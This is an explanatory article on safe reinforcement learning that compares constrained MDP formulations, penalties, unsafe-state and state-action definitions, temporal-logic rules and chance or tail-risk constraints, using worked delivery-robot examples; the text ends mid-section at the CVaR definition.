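# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints on unsafe states and state-action pairs: formulations, guarantees and what they assume can be observed

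## What does safe reinforcement learning add to ordinary reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical score after each action and shifts over time towards behaviour that scores higher. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games, steer robots and cool data centres, and companies use it to fine-tune language models.

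Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is a problem when an error can hurt somebody. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random within reach of the people who work beside it. Safe reinforcement learning deals with such cases. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximize reward in problems where reasonable performance or safety constraints matter "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Most recent work does this by adding a second signal to the reward, called a cost, and setting a limit that the cost must not exceed.

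### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment (such as a robot's position and speed), and a set of actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. Each step also brings a reward, a single number. The agent sees the state before it acts, an assumption that fails for many real robots and that a later section drops.

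A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state a probability for every action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, so a policy may always do the same thing in a given state or may in effect roll dice. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run. In tasks without a natural end, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the rewards that lie further in the future, so that the sum stays finite:

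$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce. Tasks that end, such as one delivery or one game, come in episodes, and the rewards in each episode can simply be added up. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. The agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance, so it finds out what an action leads to by taking it.

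Policies with similar average returns can have very different worst outcomes. García and Fernández reproduce a small example from the 1990s, due to Heger, in which two policies have average returns of 311 and 310 (plus a later reward that both share). The first policy sometimes gets only 44, while the second gets 310 every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first because its average is higher.

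### A cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps everything above and adds a cost function and a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. The cost is a number attached to each step, just as the reward is, and it measures how unsafe the step was. In their own experiments it is 1 whenever the agent is in an unsafe state. Adding up the costs of a run and averaging over runs gives the expected cost of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$, by the same formula as for reward. With a limit $d$, which some papers call a threshold or a budget, the problem becomes

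$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A policy that meets the condition is called feasible, and the agent's task is to find the best feasible policy, if one exists. A problem may have several costs, such as collisions and battery use, each with its own limit.

A cost differs from a negative reward because reducing it further gains nothing once it is under its limit, whereas more reward is always better. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei conjecture that separating cost from reward also has a practical advantage, because costs can transfer between tasks when rewards do not. For example, a reward for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot that must assemble something else, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They did not test this conjecture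 in the paper.

The most common constraint is a limit on the average total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven constraints in regular use, and the strictest must hold at every step with probability 1.

MDPs came out of the operations research of the 1950s, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* became the standard treatment of the constrained version (CMDPs). Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and safety was not the book's main concern. Research on risk in reinforcement learning developed largely separately from this theory. When García and Fernández surveyed it in 2015, they divided the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores, and constrained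 methods were only one of four groups in the first category. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues trained neural-network policies with thousands of parameters under a constraint, and in 2019 Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard formalism, with 18 simulated environments to measure progress. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) still called the version with deep neural networks relatively new. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the CMDP as the prevalent formalism, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on safe reinforcement learning.

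### A robot and two corridors

A small example makes it possible to compare guarantees numerically. A robot makes one delivery per episode and begins at a fork between two corridors. The slow corridor earns a reward of 6 and is always safe. The fast corridor earns 10, but its floor is wet with probability 0.1, and crossing a wet floor has a cost of 1. The limit is an average of 0.05 unsafe crossings per delivery.

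The fork is a state and the two corridors are the actions. The robot must choose before it can observe whether the floor is wet, so in the basic version of the example, the wet floor is part of the transition. The action "fast" leads to a dry crossing with probability 0.9 and a wet one with probability 0.1.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | No, twice the limit |
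| Always slow | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would find the always-fast policy, which breaks the limit. The always-slow policy stays within the limit, but it earns 4 fewer points of reward on every delivery and uses none of the permitted 0.05. The section on expected cost covers whether the robot can earn more than 6 without breaking the limit.

### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

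An engineer might ask why the robot needs a second number, instead of just subtracting a large penalty from the reward every time it crosses a wet floor.

Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$. Always-fast then earns $10 - 0.1\lambda$ on average and always-slow still earns 6, so the two are equal at $\lambda = 40$. With a penalty of 30, always-fast earns 7, so the robot keeps using the fast corridor and crosses a wet floor in one delivery out of ten, as often as it would with no penalty. With a penalty of 50, always-fast earns 5, and the robot never enters the fast corridor. The threshold of 40 can't be worked out from the requirement of one unsafe crossing in twenty deliveries alone.

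The tipping point also depends on the details of the task. If the fast corridor earned 20 instead of 10, the tipping point would be 140, and a penalty of 50, which used to keep the robot out, would now let it back in. If the floor were wet only 2 per cent of the time, always-fast would satisfy the limit without any penalty, yet a penalty of 300, chosen as a precaution, would still keep the robot in the slow corridor. To set the penalty well, the engineer has to know how often the floor is wet, which is what the agent is supposed to find out. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the right coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which the learning problem takes to be unknown.

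Experiments support this. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it pursued the reward and violated the constraint heavily. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports testing a range of coefficients on five simulated control tasks. Coefficients of 0.1 or less often led to high reward and frequent violations, coefficients from 1 to 100 usually led to low reward and few violations, and no single value suited every task. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), tasks where the agent could earn more needed larger penalties, as did the corridor with a reward of 20. The same paper points out that an agent earns little early in training, so a penalty that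 is right for the finished policy may outweigh the reward at the start, and the agent may then learn only to stay safe.

The engineer then has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. In *Position*, which argues against fixed penalties across deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a neural network must work without half of its parameters. Meeting that target took seven complete training runs with a penalty, but only one with a method that handled the constraint directly. On a physical robot, each run with the wrong penalty would also expose people nearby to whatever behavior that penalty produced.

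With a constraint, the designer specifies the outcome and the algorithm sets the penalty needed to reach it. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that is paid for each trip and fined for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer picks the fine at the start and never changes it, and if trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly. If the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate as a constraint, the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

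Running this procedure once and then using its final penalty as a fixed penalty does not always work, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains. Even at the ideal penalty, the penalised problem can have many solutions, some of which break the constraint. In the corridor example, both corridors have a penalised reward of 6 when the penalty is exactly 40, so the robot has no reason to prefer the policy that keeps the limit to the one that doubles it.

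The argument applies only to penalties on every unit of cost. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to cost above the limit. However, *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer constrained method, notes that smooth penalties of this second kind typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that others do so at a finite value only under extra conditions. Ramirez and colleagues also grant that a penalty may be the better tool when the quantity is only a preference, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

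Someone still has to decide what safe means when using a constraint. They must choose the limit, which García and Fernández list as a drawback of the whole approach, since a badly chosen limit is either too permissive or too restrictive. They must also write the cost function, which leads to the complaint that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that the methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. That is fair, though the learned cost is only as good as the judgements. Constraints still have a modest but worthwhile benefit, because people can debate a limit such as "at most one unsafe crossing in twenty" beforehand and check afterwards whether it was met. Anyone who relaxes that limit has to do so openly, whereas lowering a penalty from 50 to 30 looks like routine tuning.

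### Three questions for any guarantee

Many methods come with a proof that the agent will be safe, but the proofs establish very different things. Three questions help to tell them apart.

Some safety guarantees limit only the average number of unsafe events. An average of 0.05 unsafe crossings per delivery, for example, still allows three in a single morning. Other guarantees limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode, or rule out unsafe events altogether.

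A guarantee that the robot will respect the limit may apply during training or only to the finished policy. Suppose the robot spends its first 1,000 deliveries in the fast corridor before it learns to respect the limit. It will have crossed a wet floor about 100 times, where the limit would have allowed 50, and a guarantee about the finished policy does not cover those crossings. Achiam and colleagues make this distinction between their own algorithm, whose theory bounds the expected cost after each update, and methods that adjust a penalty during training, which ensure only that the final policy satisfies the constraint.

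A safety guarantee also depends on what is known in advance or can be observed. García and Fernández observe that an agent with no outside knowledge cannot avoid every bad state in a dangerous environment, because it would have to visit such a state before it could label it as bad. Even then, the agent can learn from the visit only if something detects that the state is bad. If the delivery robot's moisture sensor is dead, the recorded cost is zero in both corridors, and the always-fast policy appears to stay well below the limit.

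## How is a state or an action marked as unsafe?

Someone must decide that crossing a wet floor is unsafe before a moisture sensor can report a violation. Designers can specify what is unsafe by listing unsafe states, setting a threshold on a measured quantity, attaching a cost to actions, or stating a rule about whole sequences of events. Some dangers fit one form and not another, and with every form the algorithm still has to do part of the work of finding them.

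### Sets, thresholds and costs

The simplest way to mark what is unsafe is to specify a set of unsafe states. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) defines an unsafe state as one that violates at least one safety requirement, and an unsafe episode as one that contains such a state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives as examples a robot that collides at speed with itself or nearby objects, a car on the wrong side of the road, and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. An engineer can often name such states without knowing how the system moves between them.

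The usual cost for such a set is an indicator cost, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, its sum over a run is the number of steps spent in unsafe states. A robot that stands on a wet floor for five steps accumulates a cost of 5, although an observer might call this one incident. To count incidents instead, a designer has to end the episode at the first violation or assign the cost only when the robot enters an unsafe state from a safe one.

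Many dangers are a matter of degree. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) gives each state a cost $c(s)$ between 0 and 1 and calls the state unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The violation in a state is the excess, $\max\{c(s)-\tau,\,0\}$. With a threshold of 0.5, a state with cost 0.6 has a violation of 0.1 and a state with cost 0.9 has a violation of 0.4, whereas a binary indicator treats the two alike. If the agent gets only noisy readings of the cost, it needs many more visits to recognise that 0.51 is above the threshold than to recognise that 0.9 is. The threshold can also change from step to step, as in Wachi and colleagues' example of a speed limit that changes during a drive.

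### From unsafe states to unsafe actions

Some safety rules forbid an action in a state where other actions are allowed. For example, a car may wait at a red light, and it may be on the far side of the junction, but it may not drive across on red. Neither state is a violation, so marking states as unsafe cannot express this rule. A cost on state-action pairs, $c(s,a)$, can express it by assigning a cost to the action "drive" in the state "at a red light". Costs on states are the special case in which every action in a state has the same cost. Alternatively, a designer can keep the costs on states and add a flag such as "has just crossed on red" to the state, but this makes the set of states larger.

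A list of unsafe states also yields a list of unsafe pairs. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, mark an action if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step:

$$U(s,a) = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad P(s' \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s,a) > 0.$$

One test environment is Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. The rule marks a move as unsafe only if it is towards an adjacent hole. To write this rule, the engineer needs to know which next states are possible, but does not need to know their probabilities.

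That makes the marking easy to write but very strict. In the corridor example, the action "fast" is marked because the floor is sometimes wet, and it would still be marked if the floor were wet only once in a million crossings. A robot that avoids all marked actions always takes the slow corridor, even though the limit permits some risk. This way of marking suits a ban on unsafe events but not a limit on how often they happen.

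It also covers only one step. Anisimov and colleagues assume that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe action, which rules out the states in many physical systems where failure is unavoidable.

### States that are already lost

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. When the car is one metre from a wall, its state is not on the engineer's list of violations because it has not hit anything, but it will hit the wall whichever action it takes. One-step marking does not mark any action as unsafe while the car can still stop. It marks actions only just before the collision, when all of them are unsafe.

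Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides all states into unsafe, irrecoverable and indefinitely safe ones. The engineer specifies only the unsafe states, and the other two groups follow from that choice and the system's dynamics. For example, a car heading towards a wall becomes irrecoverable much further from the wall on an icy road than on a dry one, although the list of violations is the same. Thomas and colleagues therefore do not ask the engineer to list irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics.

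An agent that explores cautiously from one safe state to the next can also enter a state that is safe in itself but has only unsafe states around it. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) therefore checks that at least one viable path leads onward from a state before the agent moves there.

Thomas and colleagues give their main definition for deterministic systems, in which an action always has the same result. When outcomes are random, a strict ban on violations has to exclude every state from which no choice of actions is guaranteed to avoid one, even if the agent would probably avoid it. Xiong and colleagues call these states potentially unsafe.

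### Working backwards from the violations

Xiong and colleagues find these states by starting from the violations and working backwards. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of unsafe states, $H$ the last step of the episode, and $\Delta_h(s,a)$ the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Then $\mathcal{U}_H = \mathcal{U}$, and for each earlier step

$$\mathcal{U}_h = \mathcal{U}_{h+1} \cup \{s : \Delta_h(s,a) \cap \mathcal{U}_{h+1} \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a\}.$$

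A state is added to the bad set if every action available there could lead into the bad set for the next time step. In the remaining states, the safe actions are those that cannot lead into the bad set.

For example, a robot on a small map has to get from an entrance to a loading dock without falling into a stairwell. The engineer lists only the stairwell as an unsafe state, but the landing beside it slopes so steeply that a robot there always slides in.

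| State | Action | Possible next states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | any | stairwell | removed in round 1 |
| Ramp | roll | landing | removed in round 2 |
| Ramp | brake | hall (0.8) or landing (0.2) | removed in round 2 |
| Hall | fast | dock (0.9) or landing (0.1) | removed in round 2 |
| Hall | slow | dock | kept |
| Entrance | right | ramp | removed in round 3 |
| Entrance | left | hall | kept |
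| Dock | wait | dock | kept |

In the first round, the bad set contains only the stairwell. Every action on the landing leads there, so the landing joins the bad set. The second round removes any action that might end on the landing. The hall still has "slow" after "fast" is removed, so it stays safe. The ramp has both of its actions removed and joins the bad set, even though a robot that brakes there would reach the hall four times out of five. The third round removes "right" from the entrance because it leads to the ramp. A fourth round changes nothing. The robot must go left, cross the hall slowly and wait at the dock.

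The states and actions that remain form the safe subgraph. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with costs on state-action pairs. An action is safe if its own cost does not exceed the threshold and every state it can lead to still has a safe action. Suppose that going left means opening a fire door, which the robot must not do. Going left is then unsafe because of its own cost, and going right is unsafe because it can lead to a state with no safe action. The entrance therefore has no safe action, and the task has no safe solution. Both papers have to assume that the recursion does not remove the starting state.

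Pruning can also make the task easier to learn. Without "fast" and the ramp, nothing on the robot's route is random, so the robot can learn the route's return from one trip. Zuo and colleagues prove that the return of safe policies can vary less when the constraint removes random branches, and their algorithm uses this. Finding out which actions to prune can be hard, however. An agent without a map may need a great many trips to discover that an action leads to the landing once in ten thousand attempts.

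The recursion can misclassify states near the end of an episode. If the robot is on the ramp one step before the end, it can roll onto the landing, and the episode stops before it falls. The definition above marks the ramp as safe at that step, although the real robot would slide into the stairwell a moment later. A designer who uses short episodes can therefore classify a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable, unless the final states are checked separately.

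Removing every action that could lead to harm may leave the agent with few actions to choose from. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, treat a state as safe if the best available policy has less than a chosen probability $\epsilon$ of ever reaching a violation from it. On the map, that probability is 1 on the landing and 0.2 on the ramp, and taking "fast" in the hall carries a risk of 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the robot could use "fast" but would still have to avoid the ramp. Several small risks in one run can add up to more than $\epsilon$, so Goodall and Belardinelli divide $\epsilon$ among the steps. For systems with continuous positions and speeds, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) defines the safe set similarly, as the states left after removing larger and larger sets of unrecoverable states.

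### How far ahead the agent has to look

An agent with a complete map can run the recursion until nothing changes, but one that predicts the future with a learned model usually looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and misses any later violation. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume that entering any irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, $H^*$. For the car, this is roughly the time it takes to stop. Goodall and Belardinelli make a similar assumption and give the example of a submarine that runs out of oxygen within a known time if it fails to resurface.

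The assumption can fail in ordinary settings. The delivery robot might go through a one-way door into a wing without a charger, then run out of battery 500 steps later and stall across a fire exit. The stall is unavoidable once the door closes, but a planner that looks only 10 steps ahead can't detect it. Looking further ahead makes the predictions less reliable, because the errors of a learned model compound from step to step. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps on simulated walking and running robots and used 10, which worked slightly better.

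The same number determines how large a penalty has to be. Thomas and colleagues replace the reward with $-C$ at every step after a violation. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state can earn at most the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H^*$ steps before the penalties start. A safe action allows the agent to earn at least the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action is always better if

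$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough when $H^* = 10$. For the robot with 500 steps of battery, the penalty must be above 151. A fixed penalty works here, unlike in the corridor example, because no violations are allowed and actions have deterministic results.

The argument has a problem when transitions are random. In the extension that Thomas and colleagues sketch, a state-action pair is irrecoverable if the chance of a violation is at least $p$ even under the best policy. From such a pair, a violation must occur within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The penalty formula has $q\gamma^H - p$ in the denominator, so it gives a usable value only if $q$ is larger than $p$, which Thomas and colleagues note is impossible. As in the corridors, a fixed penalty is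 a poor way to enforce a limit on risk.

### Rules that depend on the past

Suppose a robot may give a patient at most three doses of a painkiller a day, and the state consists only of the patient's condition and the hour. At six in the evening, another dose is acceptable if the patient has had two and forbidden if the patient has had three, but the state and the action are the same in both cases. No set of unsafe states or state-action pairs can therefore express the rule. A policy that depends only on this state cannot follow the rule properly either, because it has to treat both patients alike.

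Adding a counter to the state fixes this. The counter starts at 0 each midnight and goes up by one with each dose, and its fifth value, "more than three", marks a state as unsafe. The rule is now an ordinary set of unsafe states, so the backward recursion works as before, but there are five times as many states. The increase is much larger if the limit applies to any period of 24 hours and the robot decides once an hour, because the state must then record when the earlier doses were given. Up to three doses can fall in the preceding 23 hours in 2,048 different ways, and a straightforward memory needs a value for each.

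Goodall and Belardinelli generalise this repair to safety properties, which are requirements whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. They call a sequence of events a bad prefix if it breaks the requirement and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. The fourth dose of the day completes a bad prefix. If a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads events one at a time) can recognise all the bad prefixes, the designer runs it alongside the MDP and uses the pair $(s,q)$ of the original state and the automaton's state as the new state. After each step the automaton moves to $q' = \delta(q, L(s'))$, where $L(s')$ lists the relevant facts that hold in the next state $s'$, such as "dose just given". A pair is unsafe if the automaton has recognised a bad prefix, so the probability of breaking the rule equals the probability of reaching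 an unsafe pair.

Designers rarely draw these automata by hand. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next" to ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and software translates it. Goodall and Belardinelli tested two rules in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers on a limited supply of oxygen. One rule was

$$\Box(\text{diver} \rightarrow \Diamond^{\le 30}\,\text{surface}),$$

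which requires that the submarine always reach the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Its automaton needs 31 states, mostly to count. The other rule forbade surfacing without a diver, running out of oxygen and being hit, and needed only 5. Enforcing both at once could multiply the number of states by as much as 155. In these experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli avoided building the combined states and trained a recurrent neural network to summarise the past instead. Their agent earned more than the other methods they tested and had a low violation rate, but its guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the network.

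The automaton can also represent requirements that change during a task. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) derives a separate safety condition for each stage of a robot's task by finding the events that would make completion impossible from that stage. It uses signal temporal logic, which expresses each condition as a number, such as the distance to an obstacle, so the formula shows both whether the condition holds and by what margin. The agent has to keep the smallest margin in a run above zero, so the designer doesn't have to choose a cost limit. However, the formal constraint applies to the average of this smallest margin over runs, so runs with large margins can offset one with a collision.

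Some duties cannot be expressed as safety properties. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a robot that meets people who have fallen into a river and cannot climb out, but are in no danger of drowning. The robot has a duty to rescue them eventually, and no finite delay violates that duty, because the robot could still rescue them later. Logicians call such a requirement a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, as the 30-step limit does in Seaquest. Dargasz also doubts that rescue is best treated as a constraint, even with a deadline, because it requires the robot to take up a different task, not just to avoid something during its own.

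### Rules learned from examples

All these methods require somebody to write the rule, but a learning algorithm can do part of this work. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) learns an automaton for the task from demonstrations and combines it with a hand-written safety automaton, either during learning or afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) learn the safety rule itself. They argue that people may be unable to state a rule or put numbers on it but can still recognise an unsafe run.

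Their training data are runs, or pieces of runs, with a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for the whole piece. A recurrent network reads each piece step by step and keeps a summary $h_t$ of what has happened so far. At each step it estimates the probability that this step is safe, and the product of these probabilities is the estimate for the run:

$$P(\text{run is safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ is safe} \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

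Because the estimates for the steps are multiplied, one unsafe step is enough to mark a whole run as unsafe. Five steps at 0.99 give 0.95, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the product falls below 0.01. This lets the network learn which steps made a run unsafe without labels for individual steps. In long runs, the estimates for safe steps have to be very close to 1, since 1,000 steps at 0.99 give a probability of less than one in ten thousand.

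The policy receives the summary $h_t$ together with the state, so the summary serves the same purpose as the dose counter. When Low and Kumar left it out, the policy could not fully comply with the constraint. A learned summary is harder to check than a counter, because nobody can read the rule from it or run an exact recursion on it. The method also needs examples of unsafe behaviour before safe training can begin. In their experiments, these came from first training an agent without any constraint, which is easy to do in a simulator but not with a real patient.

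## Must unsafe events be rare on average, unlikely, or impossible?

Once a designer has defined an unsafe event, someone must decide how much of it to allow. In the corridor example, the limit is an average of 0.05 wet crossings per delivery. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, the floor is wet or dry independently each time, and the robot uses up the whole limit by taking the fast corridor half the time. It then makes 20 × 0.05 = 1 wet crossing a day on average. The probability of a day with no wet crossings is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent, so the robot crosses a wet floor at least once on 64 per cent of days, and three or more times on 7.5 per cent. A hospital that wanted most days to pass without an incident would need a different constraint.

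### Seven ways to write the limit

Each of the seven constraints that Wachi and colleagues compare limits an average, a probability or every run, and applies either to a whole episode or to each step. In the table, an episode is one day of deliveries with steps numbered from 0 to $H$, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. "Almost sure" means with probability 1.

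| Constraint | Formula | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le d$ | Wet crossings average at most one a day |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_h \gamma^h \mathbb{1}(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right] \le d$ | The same, if each wet crossing is one visit |
| Joint chance constraint | $P_\pi(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h) \le \delta$ | At most 5% of days include a wet crossing |
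| Expected cost per step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_h,a_h)] \le d_h$ for every $h$ | Each delivery has a risk of at most 0.05 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | $P_\pi\left(\sum_h \gamma^h c(s_h,a_h) \le d\right) = 1$ | No day includes more than one wet crossing |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed threshold | $P_\pi(c(s_h,a_h) \le d) = 1$ for every $h$ | No delivery includes a wet crossing |
| Almost-sure cost per step, changing threshold | $P_\pi(c(s_h,a_h) \le d_h) = 1$ for every $h$ | The cost allowed differs between deliveries |

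Some rules only make sense if they apply at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey of such rules, gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. The rule depends only on the current state, and a single violation breaks the glass.

Limits on averages convert into one another less neatly. Wachi and colleagues rewrite a limit on expected cumulative cost as a limit on expected cost per step, where the threshold at each step is the average budget that remains. That average depends on the policy, so a designer can't set the thresholds in advance. Fixed thresholds are stricter than the cumulative limit. For example, a robot that goes fast on its first ten deliveries and slow on the last ten averages one wet crossing a day, but it exceeds a threshold of 0.05 per delivery on each of the first ten.

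Many theorems guarantee safety "with high probability", which is easy to mistake for a joint chance constraint. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the probability is over the randomness of the learning process. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the algorithm selects has an expected cost within the limit, but the cost of a single run under such a policy can still exceed it.

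### The chance of at least one violation

An algorithm can learn about an expected cost in the same way as it learns about reward, because both are sums over steps. The probability of at least one unsafe event is not a sum of this kind, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe visits instead. This works because the expected number is never smaller than the probability. If $A_h$ is the event that the state at step $h$ is unsafe, then

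$$P\left(\text{some } A_h \text{ occurs}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{h=0}^{H} P(A_h) \;=\; \sum_{h=0}^{H} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(A_h)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \mathbb{1}(A_h)\right].$$

The inequality is the union bound. A day with three wet crossings counts once on the left and three times on the right, so the left side cannot be larger. The equalities hold because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, and because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Neither step requires the events to be independent. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use the bound in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* to obtain a chance constraint from an ordinary constrained problem.

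To keep the chance of a wet crossing to 5 per cent a day by this method, the robot may make at most 0.05 wet crossings a day on average, or 0.0025 per delivery. The floor is wet one time in ten, so the robot may go fast on 2.5 per cent of its deliveries, and it earns an average of 6 + 4 × 0.025 = 6.1 per delivery. The true chance of a wet crossing is then 4.9 per cent a day, close to the bound of 5 per cent. The bound is looser when the risks are larger. At 0.05 wet crossings per delivery, the bound is 100 per cent a day, while the true chance is 64 per cent.

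It is also loose when violations come in clusters, and a policy can exploit this. Suppose the robot takes the fast corridor for its first delivery on half of all days. If it crosses a wet floor on that delivery, it takes the fast corridor on all 19 remaining deliveries. Otherwise, it takes the slow corridor until evening. The chance of at least one wet crossing in a day is 0.5 × 0.1, exactly 5 per cent, and the robot earns 6.29 per delivery. No policy earns more under the exact chance constraint, yet this one makes nearly three times as many wet crossings as the union bound would allow. The first wet crossing already makes the day count as unsafe, so later ones have no effect on the constraint.

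Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much reward the union bound can cost. If $P^\star$ is the best return under the chance constraint and $\hat P^\star$ is the best return when expected visits may not exceed $\delta$, then

$$\hat P^\star \;\le\; P^\star \;\le\; \hat P^\star + \hat\lambda^\star\, \delta\, \frac{H}{H+1}.$$

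The Lagrange multiplier $\hat\lambda^\star$ is the reward that the agent gives up per unit reduction in the fraction of unsafe steps. For the robot it is 800, because avoiding one wet crossing reduces the reward by 40 points and one crossing is a twentieth of the day. The daily return under the union bound is 122, the true optimum is 125.8, and the formula guarantees only that the optimum is at most 160.

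Chen and colleagues regard the exact chance constraint as the better trade-off between reward and safety. That is right when the first violation ends the episode, as a crash does. When the agent can continue and do more harm, part of the extra reward may come from repeated violations. The two constraints are equivalent at $\delta = 0$, because a nonnegative count with mean zero is zero with probability one.

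### Equal averages, unequal worst cases

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within the paper's limit of 25. A policy that has a cost of 10 in every episode has the same average.

| | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
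| Episodes with any cost | 100% | 10% |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 10% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 10 | 100 |

A limit on average cost treats the two policies alike. A limit on the chance of any cost favours the erratic policy, and a limit on the cost of the worst episodes favours the steady one. The right choice depends on how harm grows with cost. If the cost counts minutes near a loud machine, ten minutes every day is probably better than an occasional 100. If it counts collisions with people, even one matters, and a day without any is very important.

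To limit the worst episodes, researchers use the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that comes from finance. For a random episode cost $C$ and a fraction $\alpha$, it is the average cost of the worst $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

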